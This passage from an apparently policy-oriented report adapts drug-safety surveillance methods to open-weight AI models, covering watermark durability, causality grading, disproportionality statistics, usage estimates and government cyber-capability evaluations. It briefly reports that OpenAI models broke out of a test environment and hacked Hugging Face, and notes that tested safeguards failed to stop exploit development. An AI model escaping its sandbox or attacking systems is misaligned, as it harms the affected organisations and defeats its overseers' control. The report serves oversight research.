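*z* = (*G* − γ*n*) / √(*n*γ(1 − γ)).

A high proportion of green tokens is stronger evidence in a long answer than in a short one. With γ = 0.25, ordinary text of 200 tokens is expected to contain 50 green tokens. Finding 75 gives *z* ≈ 4.1, which ordinary text would reach less than once in 10,000 samples. The same proportion in 50 tokens gives *z* ≈ 2, which happens by chance a few times in a hundred.

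An inference provider can add a watermark, a detectable pattern, to text while generating it. People who run downloaded weights control that step themselves, so researchers have tried training models to produce the watermark unaided. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, put such a watermark into a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, modified the model in ordinary ways, and had it continue news-style text for 200 tokens. They set the detector to flag 5% of unmarked text by mistake.

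| Change to the marked model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% |
| Removal of half the weights | 98–100% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, small add-on only | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, all weights | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, small add-on only | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, all weights | 22% |

The fine-tuning rows show the results after 2,500 training steps. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer test, reported in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*. They detected about 98% of marked texts before fine-tuning, at a stricter 1% false alarm rate. After fine-tuning a model for German or maths, they detected 15% to 25% in the area it was trained on and 28% to 40% in other areas. Their training method makes the mark more durable under merging, by 25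 percentage points on average for one common technique.

Watermarks are attractive because an investigator needs only the text and the detection key, so even a screenshot might be enough. But a 1% false alarm rate matters a lot when few of the texts come from the marked model. Suppose an agency screens 10,000 harmful texts, 100 of them from that model. With 98% detection, it gets 98 correct matches and 99 false ones. If fine-tuning has cut detection to 30%, only 30 of its 129 matches are correct. A match is then a lead to follow up, and the lack of one is very weak evidence that the text came from elsewhere.

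Most existing models may have no identifying mark. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, and for several image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and found no mention of provenance techniques. Some developers may use them without saying so. Nearly all the tests above are for language models, so they offer little help to the student whose classmate used an image model to make sexual images of her.

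### Grading the cause

Once investigators know the product, they still have to judge whether it did the damage. Drug investigators have two widely used aids for this.

The Naranjo scale, which dates from 1981, has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the link between drug and event "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its international database of drug reports, use descriptions instead of points. In the WHO-UMC system, a link is "probable" if the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping the drug. For a link to be "certain", the event must also be distinctive and have no other possible cause, and a rechallenge should confirm the link if necessary. If another illness or drug could equally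 well explain the event, the link is only "possible".

A dechallenge, stopping the drug, is usually safe and often happens anyway. A rechallenge, giving the drug again, is more informative but may injure the patient a second time, so doctors seldom attempt one after a serious reaction. On the Naranjo scale, a reaction that returns on rechallenge scores 2 points, while one that fades on dechallenge scores 1.

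Open weights mostly remove this difficulty. An investigator can load the same file, give it the same input and see whether the harmful output comes back, without anyone having to act on it. The test costs little, and others can repeat it hundreds of times, even years later, on their own machines. The equivalent of a dechallenge is to swap in another model, ideally the parent model, while keeping everything else the same.

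However, rerunning a model tests only whether the model produced the output. Whether the output caused the injury depends on what a person did with it, and an investigator cannot rerun a person's actions to check.

Even the first link, from the weights to the harmful output, can be hard to test. The input includes the whole conversation, the operator's standing instructions, and any documents or search results the system fetched, some of which may have changed since. A false statement may have come from a web page rather than the weights. Without logs, an investigator could search for a prompt that produces the harmful output, but many models can be made to produce almost anything with enough attempts, so finding such a prompt would prove little.

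Random sampling also makes a harmful answer hard to reproduce, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the answer appears in 5% of runs, ten reruns will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The Naranjo scale deducts a point when a reaction does not recur on rechallenge, which would be much too harsh after only ten runs of a model. It makes more sense to run the model several hundred times with the original settings and report how often the harmful answer appears.

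A rechallenge can show only so much when a person intended the harm. If malware requests code from an open model, rerunning the request will probably confirm that the model writes it. It is harder to tell whether the attacker would have managed without that model. Trying the same request on other freely available models gives some idea. If several of them write equally good code, the original model probably made little difference, even though it produced the code used in the attack.

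### From an answer to a grade

This example returns to the charity whose health chatbot runs on a fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, with some invented details. A woman who takes simvastatin for her cholesterol is prescribed clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Clarithromycin slows the body's removal of simvastatin, and the combination can destroy muscle. She reads the leaflet, stops the simvastatin and asks the chatbot whether she needed to. It replies that the two drugs are safe together, and she restarts the simvastatin that evening. Six days later she is in hospital with muscle breakdown. Doctors stop both drugs and she recovers.

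The charity hands over its file and logs. The file's hash matches nothing public, as expected after fine-tuning. The charity says it started from gpt-oss-20b, so the investigator checks this by comparing the two sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues' method would suit this comparison better than Thakur and Khoury's because it doesn't need a stock of unrelated models of the same shape, though someone would first have to adapt it to this architecture.

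The investigator then reruns the logged conversation 200 times with the original settings. The charity's model calls the combination safe 62 times, or 31%. OpenAI's original model, in the same set-up, does so 3 times. Removing the charity's standing instructions makes little difference. The fault therefore lies mainly in the charity's fine-tuning. The report should count against the charity's derivative, with gpt-oss-20b recorded as the parent, because naming only "gpt-oss" would attribute the fault to the wrong weights.

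For the injury, the investigator treats following the advice as the exposure and works through the Naranjo questions:

| Question | Yes | No | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive earlier reports exist? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
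| Did it also occur with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Was the drug at toxic levels in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Did its severity vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not applicable) |
| Had the patient reacted similarly before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The total is 6, or "probable", and the WHO-UMC descriptions lead to the same grade. The reruns reproduced a sentence and not a muscle injury, so they should not count as a re-exposure, and OpenAI's original should not count as a placebo. Counting both would add 3 points and make the link "definite". The scale was designed for drugs, so the total is a rough guide here. A better record would give two grades, "certain" for the model having produced the advice and "probable" for the advice having caused the injury.

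The second grade depends heavily on the woman having stopped the simvastatin before she asked. If she had been taking both drugs and never meant to stop, the prescription alone could explain what happened. The fifth question would then subtract a point instead of adding two, and the total would fall to 3, or "possible". If the charity had kept no logs, the first grade would be lower instead. The investigator could still show that the model often gives this advice, but the only evidence that it gave the advice to her would be her word or her screenshot.

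## Finding a signal in reports by disproportionality analysis

The Naranjo scale and the WHO-UMC categories grade one report at a time. A regulator with thousands of reports also needs a way to choose which combinations of product and harm to investigate, and the usual method is disproportionality analysis. It tests whether a harm makes up a larger share of the reports about one product than of the reports about all other products in the database.

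The test is attractive for open weights because it doesn't require knowing how many people use the product. But its result describes what people report, which can differ a good deal from what happens to them. The European Medicines Agency therefore calls a high result in EudraVigilance a "signal of disproportionate reporting". *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) argues that this term should be kept distinct from "signal", because it describes only the output of a calculation.

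### The two-by-two table

Suppose that a database holds 2,000 reports about AI models. Sixty of them name an open model, Model X, and 12 of those 60 concern unsafe advice about combining medicines. Of the 1,940 reports about other models, 88 concern the same kind of advice. (All these figures are invented.) Every report belongs in one of four cells:

| | Unsafe medicine advice | Any other event | Total |
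|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | *a* = 12 | *b* = 48 | 60 |
| All other models | *c* = 88 | *d* = 1,852 | 1,940 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | *N* = 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the reports about Model X by its share of the reports about the other models:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (12/60) / (88/1,940) ≈ 4.4.

Unsafe medicine advice accounts for 20% of the reports about Model X and about 4.5% of the rest. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

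ROR = *ad*/*bc* = (12 × 1,852) / (48 × 88) ≈ 5.3.

The two measures nearly agree when the event is a small part of every product's reports, and drift apart as it becomes a larger part. An approximate 95% interval for the ROR comes from its logarithm:

ln ROR ± 1.96 √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*).

For Model X this gives a range of 2.7 to 10.3. The term 1/*a* makes up about 70% of the sum under the root, so the precision depends mostly on the 12 reports in the first cell. Doubling the rest of the database would hardly narrow the range.

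A third measure starts from the number of reports one would expect if the model and the event had nothing to do with each other:

*E* = (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*N* = (60 × 100)/2,000 = 3.

The database has 12, four times as many. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, after adding a half to both counts:

IC = log₂[(*a* + 0.5)/(*E* + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5/3.5) ≈ 1.8.

Ignoring the added halves, an IC of 0 means the database has as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many.

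*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) points out a weakness in all three measures. A drug safety database contains only people who took some drug, so it can't show how often the event happens to people who took none, and analysts have to use reports about other drugs as a stand-in. For AI, the expected count of 3 likewise reflects what people happen to report about other models.

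### Thresholds and shrinkage

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who developed the PRR, flagged a pair if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the whole table departs from what chance would produce, and 4 is roughly the level that an unrelated pair would exceed one time in twenty. A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue used a different rule, three reports and a lower 95% limit above 1 for the PRR. Analysts commonly apply the same limit to the ROR, though some ask for five reports. For the IC, the lower limit must exceed 0. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, calculates that limit as

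IC − 3.3(*a* + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(*a* + 0.5)^(−3/2).

Model X passes every one of these tests:

| Measure | Value for Model X | Lower 95% limit | Limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.4 | 2.6 | above 1 |
| ROR | 5.3 | 2.7 | above 1 |
| IC | 1.8 | 0.9 | above 0 |

Its chi-squared value is about 26, using the usual correction for small tables.

Adding 0.5 to the observed and expected counts in the IC matters most when counts are small. If an obscure derivative has one report and an expected count of 0.02, the raw ratio is 50, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5/0.52, or about 2.9. For a pair with 1,200 reports and an expected count of 300, the ratio only falls from 4 to 3.995. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls poorly supported ratios towards 1. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors* applied it because events with very low expected counts can produce spurious associations.

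The justification is Bayesian. An analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different ratios are before anyone looks at the reports for a particular pair. Suppose the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*E*, where λ is the true ratio, and the prior for λ is a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to ½. The average of λ is then 1 under the prior and exactly (*a* + ½)/(*E* + ½) after *a* reports.

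A prior centred on 1 makes sense because most products have no special link with most events. *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2025) explains that the more pairs an analyst examines, the more likely at least one unrelated pair is to show a high ratio by chance. If 5,000 reports were spread evenly over 200 models and 50 kinds of event, with no real link anywhere, each of the 10,000 pairs would have an expected count of 0.5. About 144 pairs would collect three or more reports by chance, and Evans and colleagues' rule would flag them all. The IC rule needs four reports at this expected count, so it would flag about 18, but it would also miss a real problem with only three reports until a fourth arrived.

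The halves are a fixed, rather crude prior. The more elaborate Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker estimates its prior from the ratios across the whole database, and commonly flags a pair if the lower end of the pair's 90% interval is at least 2. All these rules discard information by reducing the result to a yes or no. Tan and colleagues' review compares two drug-event pairs with an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other with an interval of 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as signals, but the second estimate is far more reliable.

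### One model under twelve names

Now suppose that the 60 reports about Model X concern 12 derivatives with different names, each with five reports, one of them about unsafe medicine advice. An analyst who doesn't know that they are related will build 12 separate tables. Each has *a* = 1, *b* = 4, *c* = 99 and *d* = 1,896, which gives a PRR of about 4.0. The ratio has hardly changed, but no name has the three cases that the rules require. The ROR's interval now runs from about 0.5 to 43 and the lower limit of the IC is −2.8, so the analyst would flag none of the derivatives.

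Dropping the three-case minimum wouldn't help much. In the database of 10,000 unrelated pairs, nearly 4,000 would have at least one report by chance, and each of those pairs would have a PRR of at least 2. The remedy is to recognise the 12 names as one family, using self-declared parentage or the tests of weights and answers described earlier, and add up their reports.

Adding up a family's reports can also hide a fault. Suppose instead that one derivative has 10 reports, five of them about unsafe medicine advice, and that the rest of its family has 590 reports, 27 of them about such advice. The derivative's PRR is 11. The family as a whole has 32 such reports out of 600, and its PRR against the other 1,940 reports is only about 1.2. An analyst therefore needs to test both the family total, which best reveals faults inherited from the parent, and each derivative separately, which best reveals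 faults from its own fine-tuning. The extra comparisons will produce extra false alarms, which the analyst has to accept.

### Publicity, duplicates and masking

Next, a newspaper covers a patient who followed Model X's advice and ended up in hospital. Twenty readers who had received similar advice from the model now report it. The first cell rises from 12 to 32, and the PRR rises with it:

(32/80) / (88/1,940) ≈ 8.8.

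The ratio has doubled, although the model gives unsafe advice just as often as before. This is called stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. The 20 reports may accurately describe real events that would otherwise have gone unreported, as the large majority do.

Publicity can also lower the ratio. If the newspaper had instead covered political bias in Model X and prompted 60 reports about that, *b* would rise from 48 to 108 and the PRR for medicine advice would fall to 2.2. Publicity about one product can also increase reports about related products. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that left the market, after which reports of muscle breakdown rose for other drugs in its class. A story about one derivative could do the same to other derivatives of the same base model. Analysts can check for these effects by comparing the ratio before and after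 the publicity. Model X already had a PRR of 4.4 before the newspaper story, so the story can't explain the original finding.

Duplicate reports have a similar effect. If the original 12 reports described four events, each reported three times, the corrected PRR would be 1.7 and Model X would fail Evans and colleagues' test. For AI, the duplicates are often news articles. The AI Incident Database had 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues' *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The self-driving car incidents they analysed had about 7.5 reports each and the deepfake incidents about 3.8. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would give each car incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident, because the press wrote more about it.

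Masking happens when one product has so many reports of an event that it raises the expected count for all the others. If a companion app with 500 reports, 300 of them about unsafe medicine advice, is added to the original database, Model X's PRR drops from 4.4 to 1.3 even though its own reports haven't changed. Excluding the app from the comparison restores the PRR to 4.4, but someone must first suspect that the app is masking the signal.

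Masking is a realistic worry for AI. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, two products, a machine that identifies microbes and an app that reads blood glucose, dominate the FDA reports on AI devices described earlier. In a table built from those reports, the "all other devices" category would contain little besides reports on those two.

### Differences in what people use a model for

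Suppose people use Model X mainly in health chatbots and most other models for writing and programming. Model X would then get more complaints about medicines even if its medical advice were as good as any other model's. The equivalent problem with drugs is confounding by indication. People with diabetes are already at higher risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs get more reports of pancreatitis whether or not they cause it.

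The usual remedy is to compare a product only with similar products. Suppose 200 of the 1,940 reports about other models concern health chatbots, and 40 of those are about unsafe medicine advice. That is 20%, the same share as for Model X, so the PRR within this group is 1 and the apparent problem disappears. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case. Early analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, the diabetes drugs mentioned earlier, with sudden kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared them with other drugs for similar patients, and later studies suggested that the drugs may even protect the kidneys.

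A narrow comparison can also remove a true signal. Cutroneo and colleagues warn that a cancer drug's damage to the heart may disappear in a comparison with other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart. The same could happen with open weights if the other health chatbots derive from the same parent model as the suspected one. An inherited fault would then appear in both rows of the table and cancel out. Cutroneo and colleagues prefer to test against the whole database first and use narrower comparisons as a check, and this seems right for models too.

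Some comparisons make no sense because one of the products couldn't cause the harm in question. A text-only model can't generate a sexual image, just as a medicine taken by mouth can't cause a reaction at an injection site. If most of a database's reports concern chatbots, every image model will look disproportionately linked to abuse imagery, so the only useful comparison is with other image models.

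Deliberate misuse can also bias the reports, because attackers may choose a derivative for its removed safeguards, much as doctors may give a new drug to their sickest patients. Drug safety analysts try to correct for this kind of selection, but a regulator of open models would want to know which derivatives attackers prefer.

### Why a ratio is not a rate of harm

The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 4.4 doesn't mean that Model X's users are 4.4 times as likely to receive unsafe medicine advice. Model Y, for example, has the same number of users as Model X and the same chance that any given harm leads to a report. Of its 600 reports, 27 (4.5%) are about unsafe medicine advice. That share is unremarkable, so no analyst would flag it. Yet Model Y has given unsafe medicine advice more than twice as often as Model X, which has only 12 such reports.

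The ratio can rise because a model becomes safer. If Model X's developer fixed half of its other faults and all users adopted the new version, *b* would fall from 48 to 24 and the PRR would rise to 7.3, with no change in the advice about medicines. A model that is equally bad at everything would have a PRR near 1 for every type of harm. To estimate the rate of harm, an investigator needs to know how much people use the model and what fraction of harms they report.

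It would therefore be a mistake to rank models by their ratios or to treat the lack of a signal as proof that a model is safe. Hammad and colleagues add that even an apparently strong signal can be wrong. Statins, the cholesterol drugs that include simvastatin, had a disproportionate number of reports of the nerve disease ALS, but an FDA investigation and later population studies found no increase in risk.

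### How often the signals turn out to be real

Evans and colleagues tried the PRR retrospectively on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting in the UK's Yellow Card database. They found 481 drug-reaction pairs that met their criteria between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were already known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82 pairs, needed further evaluation.

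The first figure is encouraging because it shows that the method can detect real reactions from reports alone. But it may overstate how well the method works, since doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have already heard of. The study's abstract doesn't state how many known reactions the method missed or how many of the 82 turned out to be real. The 15 drugs also had many reports, and few derivatives of an open model are likely to have as many.

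*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) examines what happened to newer signals after publication. Loke and colleagues collected 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs from published disproportionality studies, then searched PubMed and the later papers that cited those studies. Other researchers had cited the studies a median of seven times, but Loke and colleagues found no study that confirmed any of the 56 reactions. For one, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, a later patient study found no link between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

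The other 55 signals could still be real. Regulators and manufacturers may have investigated some of them without publishing, and some studies may still have been under way. But the result does show that publishing a signal gives nobody a strong reason to check it. Free databases and online calculators let researchers run hundreds of comparisons quickly, while a proper follow-up study takes far more work.

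Comparisons of ratios with better evidence have produced mixed results. Loke and colleagues describe one covering 125 adverse effects of six drugs, in which the RORs correlated only weakly with the results of systematic reviews. Another team found a significant correlation for 15 drug-event pairs, but it had selected pairs with well-established evidence of harm, which made agreement more likely.

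The quality of the studies is part of the problem. Hammad and colleagues, who all work for the drug company Takeda, cite an assessment of 100 published analyses in which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, reactions or comparators, and 32% didn't state their threshold for a signal. Drug companies have an obvious interest in fewer published alarms, but the academics and regulators' advisers who have studied the method make much the same complaints.

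Checking a signal is easier for open models because anyone can rerun them. Someone who suspects that Model X gives unsafe advice about medicines can test it on a few hundred pairs of medicines within a day. Such tests could rule out many false alarms before anyone publishes them.

### What an AI incident database would need

No published study appears to have calculated a PRR, an ROR or an IC from reports of AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse such data.

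*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents the most similar test. It takes reports about a single system and looks for groups of people who are over-represented in them. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but 17.5% of the reports, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. If its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a harm they experience, their true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The test also corrects for the extra false alarms that would come from checking the data repeatedly as new reports arrive.

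Dai and colleagues tested the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. The method requires knowing the make-up of the whole population of users, which a bank knows for its mortgage applicants but nobody knows for a downloaded model. Asking how uneven reporting would have to be to explain a result could still help anyone who reads a proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

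An AI database would first need reports that reflect more than news coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies must report to California's vehicle regulator. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Some mismatch is natural because the regulator also receives reports of minor bumps, but a ratio calculated from press reports would partly measure which incidents journalists choose to cover.

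Disproportionality analysis would also need many more reports. Cutroneo and colleagues describe 500 reports as the lower end of what analysts have used. The AI Incident Database has more than that, but its 1,200 incidents cover subjects as different as cars and deepfakes. If a model features in 1% of them and an event in 2%, we would expect 0.24 incidents to involve both by chance. Three such incidents would be more than 12 times the expected number, so the database could detect only very large differences. It would need about 7,500 incidents before we could expect three involving both when the event is twice as common with that model as with the rest.

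The size of an incident database is hard to interpret until its editors decide what counts as one case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved how to count a recurring failure and how to count harm from one model spread over many deployments. Mengesha and colleagues met this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which AI systems had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 matching entries from 2025, six described individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites that covered many people. They estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A two-by-two table needs one database row for each event, with the composites and tests kept separate.

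Events also need standard codes, or reports of the same harm will be split among different descriptions, just as they are split among different model names. The common terms that Balendran and colleagues proposed describe data and models, but a disproportionality test needs standard terms for harms. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, though Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers all its entries. Abraham and colleagues addressed this by using a language model to classify every incident under a scheme from MIT, which shows that the backlog can be coded.

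The harder choice is how fine the codes should be. MIT's scheme has 24 subdomains of harm, whereas the FDA reports on six statins that Tan and colleagues used in 2025 contained 6,039 different adverse events. With 24 categories, unsafe advice about medicines would be hard to separate from other kinds of bad information, but if there were thousands, most would be empty. A few hundred codes arranged in levels would let an analyst start broad and narrow the search as reports accumulate. The codes should also distinguish injuries from malfunctions, because only 16% of the 266 reports on medical devices with machine learning cited in *From model failure to system harm* described actual harm.

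An analyst can count a report at both the family and derivative levels only if it names the model and its parent. Reports marked "unknown" belong in neither row of the table. Counting them under "all other models" would inflate the comparison group with the many untraceable abuse images and hide a real problem with any image model. When someone later identifies the model behind a report, the database should move the report to the right row and recalculate the ratios.

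## Measuring use and testing models after release

A regulator can turn a count of reports into a rate of harm only if it knows how much people use the product. Drug regulators call this amount of use exposure.

### How drug regulators estimate exposure

Sales are the simplest source of data on how much a drug is used. If a company sells 73 million tablets in a year and patients take one a day, their combined use is 73 million/365 = 200,000 patient-years. Forty reports of liver damage would then be a rate of 20 per 100,000 patient-years. Sales overstate exposure because some tablets sit unused in homes and pharmacies. Prescriptions show the intended patient and dose, though some patients never collect the drug. Insurance claims and health records are better still because they show which patients collected the drug and which illnesses doctors later diagnosed in them.

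Regulators can use records of this kind to look for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it, which is called active surveillance. In 2007 the US Congress told the FDA to build a system for this, now named Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA writes a program that might, for example, find everyone who started a certain drug and count how many had a serious bleed in the following months. Each insurer or health system runs the program on its own records and sends back only the totals.

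The blood thinner dabigatran shows why reports of harm are hard to interpret without a count of users. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for dabigatran than for warfarin, the older drug it competed with. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it. Using a pilot version of Sentinel, the FDA found that new users of warfarin had bleeds at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate of new users of dabigatran. That analysis was fairly crude. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients found fewer strokes and brain bleeds with dabigatran but more bleeding in the gut. Unlike the reports, both studies included the people who took each drug and came to no harm.

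### Downloads and derivatives

Download counts are the closest equivalent to sales figures for open weights. Hugging Face counts requests for a particular file in each model's repository, usually a small configuration file. The count includes requests that only check whether a user's existing copy is up to date.

Suppose three parties download the same model in one month. A student saves it to a disk and never opens it. A company downloads it once, copies it to 400 servers and uses it to answer questions from a million customers. A software firm's automatic test downloads it every ten minutes, or 4,320 times in 30 days, but nobody uses those copies. The counter shows 4,322 downloads, and the company's single download accounts for all million users. If 50 people report harm, that is 1.2% of downloads but 0.005% of users. If the company stops using the model the next month, the model loses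 all its users, but the monthly download count falls by at most one as a result.

Download counts can overstate or understate use. They are probably most useful as a sign of interest soon after release, and they become less reliable over time because people who already have a copy don't need to download it again. Shares of downloads may be slightly more reliable than totals. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models made up 41% of the platform's downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. Automatic downloads would not distort this percentage if they inflated every country's figures by the same proportion, but there is no particular reason to think they do.

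The same article describes a use that a download counter could not distinguish from the student's forgotten file. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had broken out of a test environment hacked Hugging Face. Commercial American models refused to process the logs because they contained live attack code, so Hugging Face ran its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

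Counts of derivatives come from the same platforms. An uploader can name the parent model on a derivative's page, and the platform adds up the pages that name it. The total is a useful indication of how many people have thought a model worth changing. It tends to overstate how many modified versions anyone relies on, because several uploaders may post the same model compressed to several sizes, and many fine-tuned versions are abandoned experiments. It also tends to understate how many modified versions exist, because private ones, such as the charity's health chatbot, never appear on the platform.

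Counting derivatives also gives each one equal weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A handful of derivatives could account for much of that harm, and the total count would not show which ones.

### Traffic and exposed servers

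Inference providers can measure use much more directly because they charge by the token and so know how many tokens each model processes. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, publishes these counts by model. The equivalent for a drug regulator would be the number of doses patients take.

Token counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier*, a comparison of open and closed models, the UK's AI Security Institute let each model use up to 100 million tokens on a single simulated cyberattack. A run that used the full allowance would equal 100,000 short chats of 1,000 tokens each. Token counts therefore exaggerate the number of users wherever automated agents do much of the work. They also leave out everyone who runs a private copy, so they understate total use by an unknown amount.

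Internet scans can find some of those private copies. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer, normally accepts requests only from that computer. If the owner opens Ollama to the network without adding a password or firewall, any stranger can query the server for the names, sizes and hashes of its models.

In January 2026, the security company SentinelOne and the internet-scanning company Censys published a count of these servers. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 of those hosts formed a persistent core that generated most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts had models set up to call tools, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

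A scan like this misses every computer behind a firewall or an ordinary home router, and every server that runs different software, so its count must fall well short of the number of self-hosted models. It also favors poorly secured machines, since a bank with a competent security team won't appear in it. The scan can also overstate use, because a home connection may change its address and be counted twice, and an installed model may never be used. Its great advantage is the hash, which, unlike any other measure here, shows exactly which weights are on machines that neither the developer nor a provider controls.

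None of these figures can serve as the denominator for a whole model. A partial denominator may be possible if inference providers answered questions the way Sentinel's partners do. A regulator could send each provider a program that finds conversations about combining medicines and checks the answers against an agreed list of dangerous pairs. If the providers reported 1,200 unsafe answers in 400,000 such conversations with one model, the rate would be 3 per 1,000, and no conversation would have left its provider. Sentinel misses people without insurance, most of whom didn't choose to be missing, but people who want to misuse a model have a reason to avoid providers that keep logs. The rate would therefore be a fair guide to bad medical advice but a poor one to deliberate misuse.

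### Testing the published file

Measuring use is harder for open weights than for medicines, but testing is easier because anyone can run the unchanged file. Tse and colleagues count this among the safety benefits of openness, since outsiders can check the developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools real attackers would use. They also caution that acting on the findings takes skill and coordination.

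Z.ai's recent models have had a lot of this attention. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and three weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Among closed American models, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closest in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and closest in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI also tested the model's safeguards, with mixed results. The safeguards did not stop the model from helping to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

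AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK comparison mentioned above, appeared the same month. Its first part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, eight needed an expert, and the rest were in between. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, as CAISI had also found, and did so at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, matched a closed model released five months before it.

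The second part was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". To take it over, a model must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI puts the overall gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the task results, because it has far fewer networks than tasks and the networks had no defenders.

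GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai let vetted security partners test it before publishing the weights, a staged release of the kind the *Standards Profile* recommends. On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders five months earlier because it could build exploits.

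*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports results from two tests. The first gave the models known bugs in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and asked for a complete working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. The second had 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, in which the model had to take full control of what a program did next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

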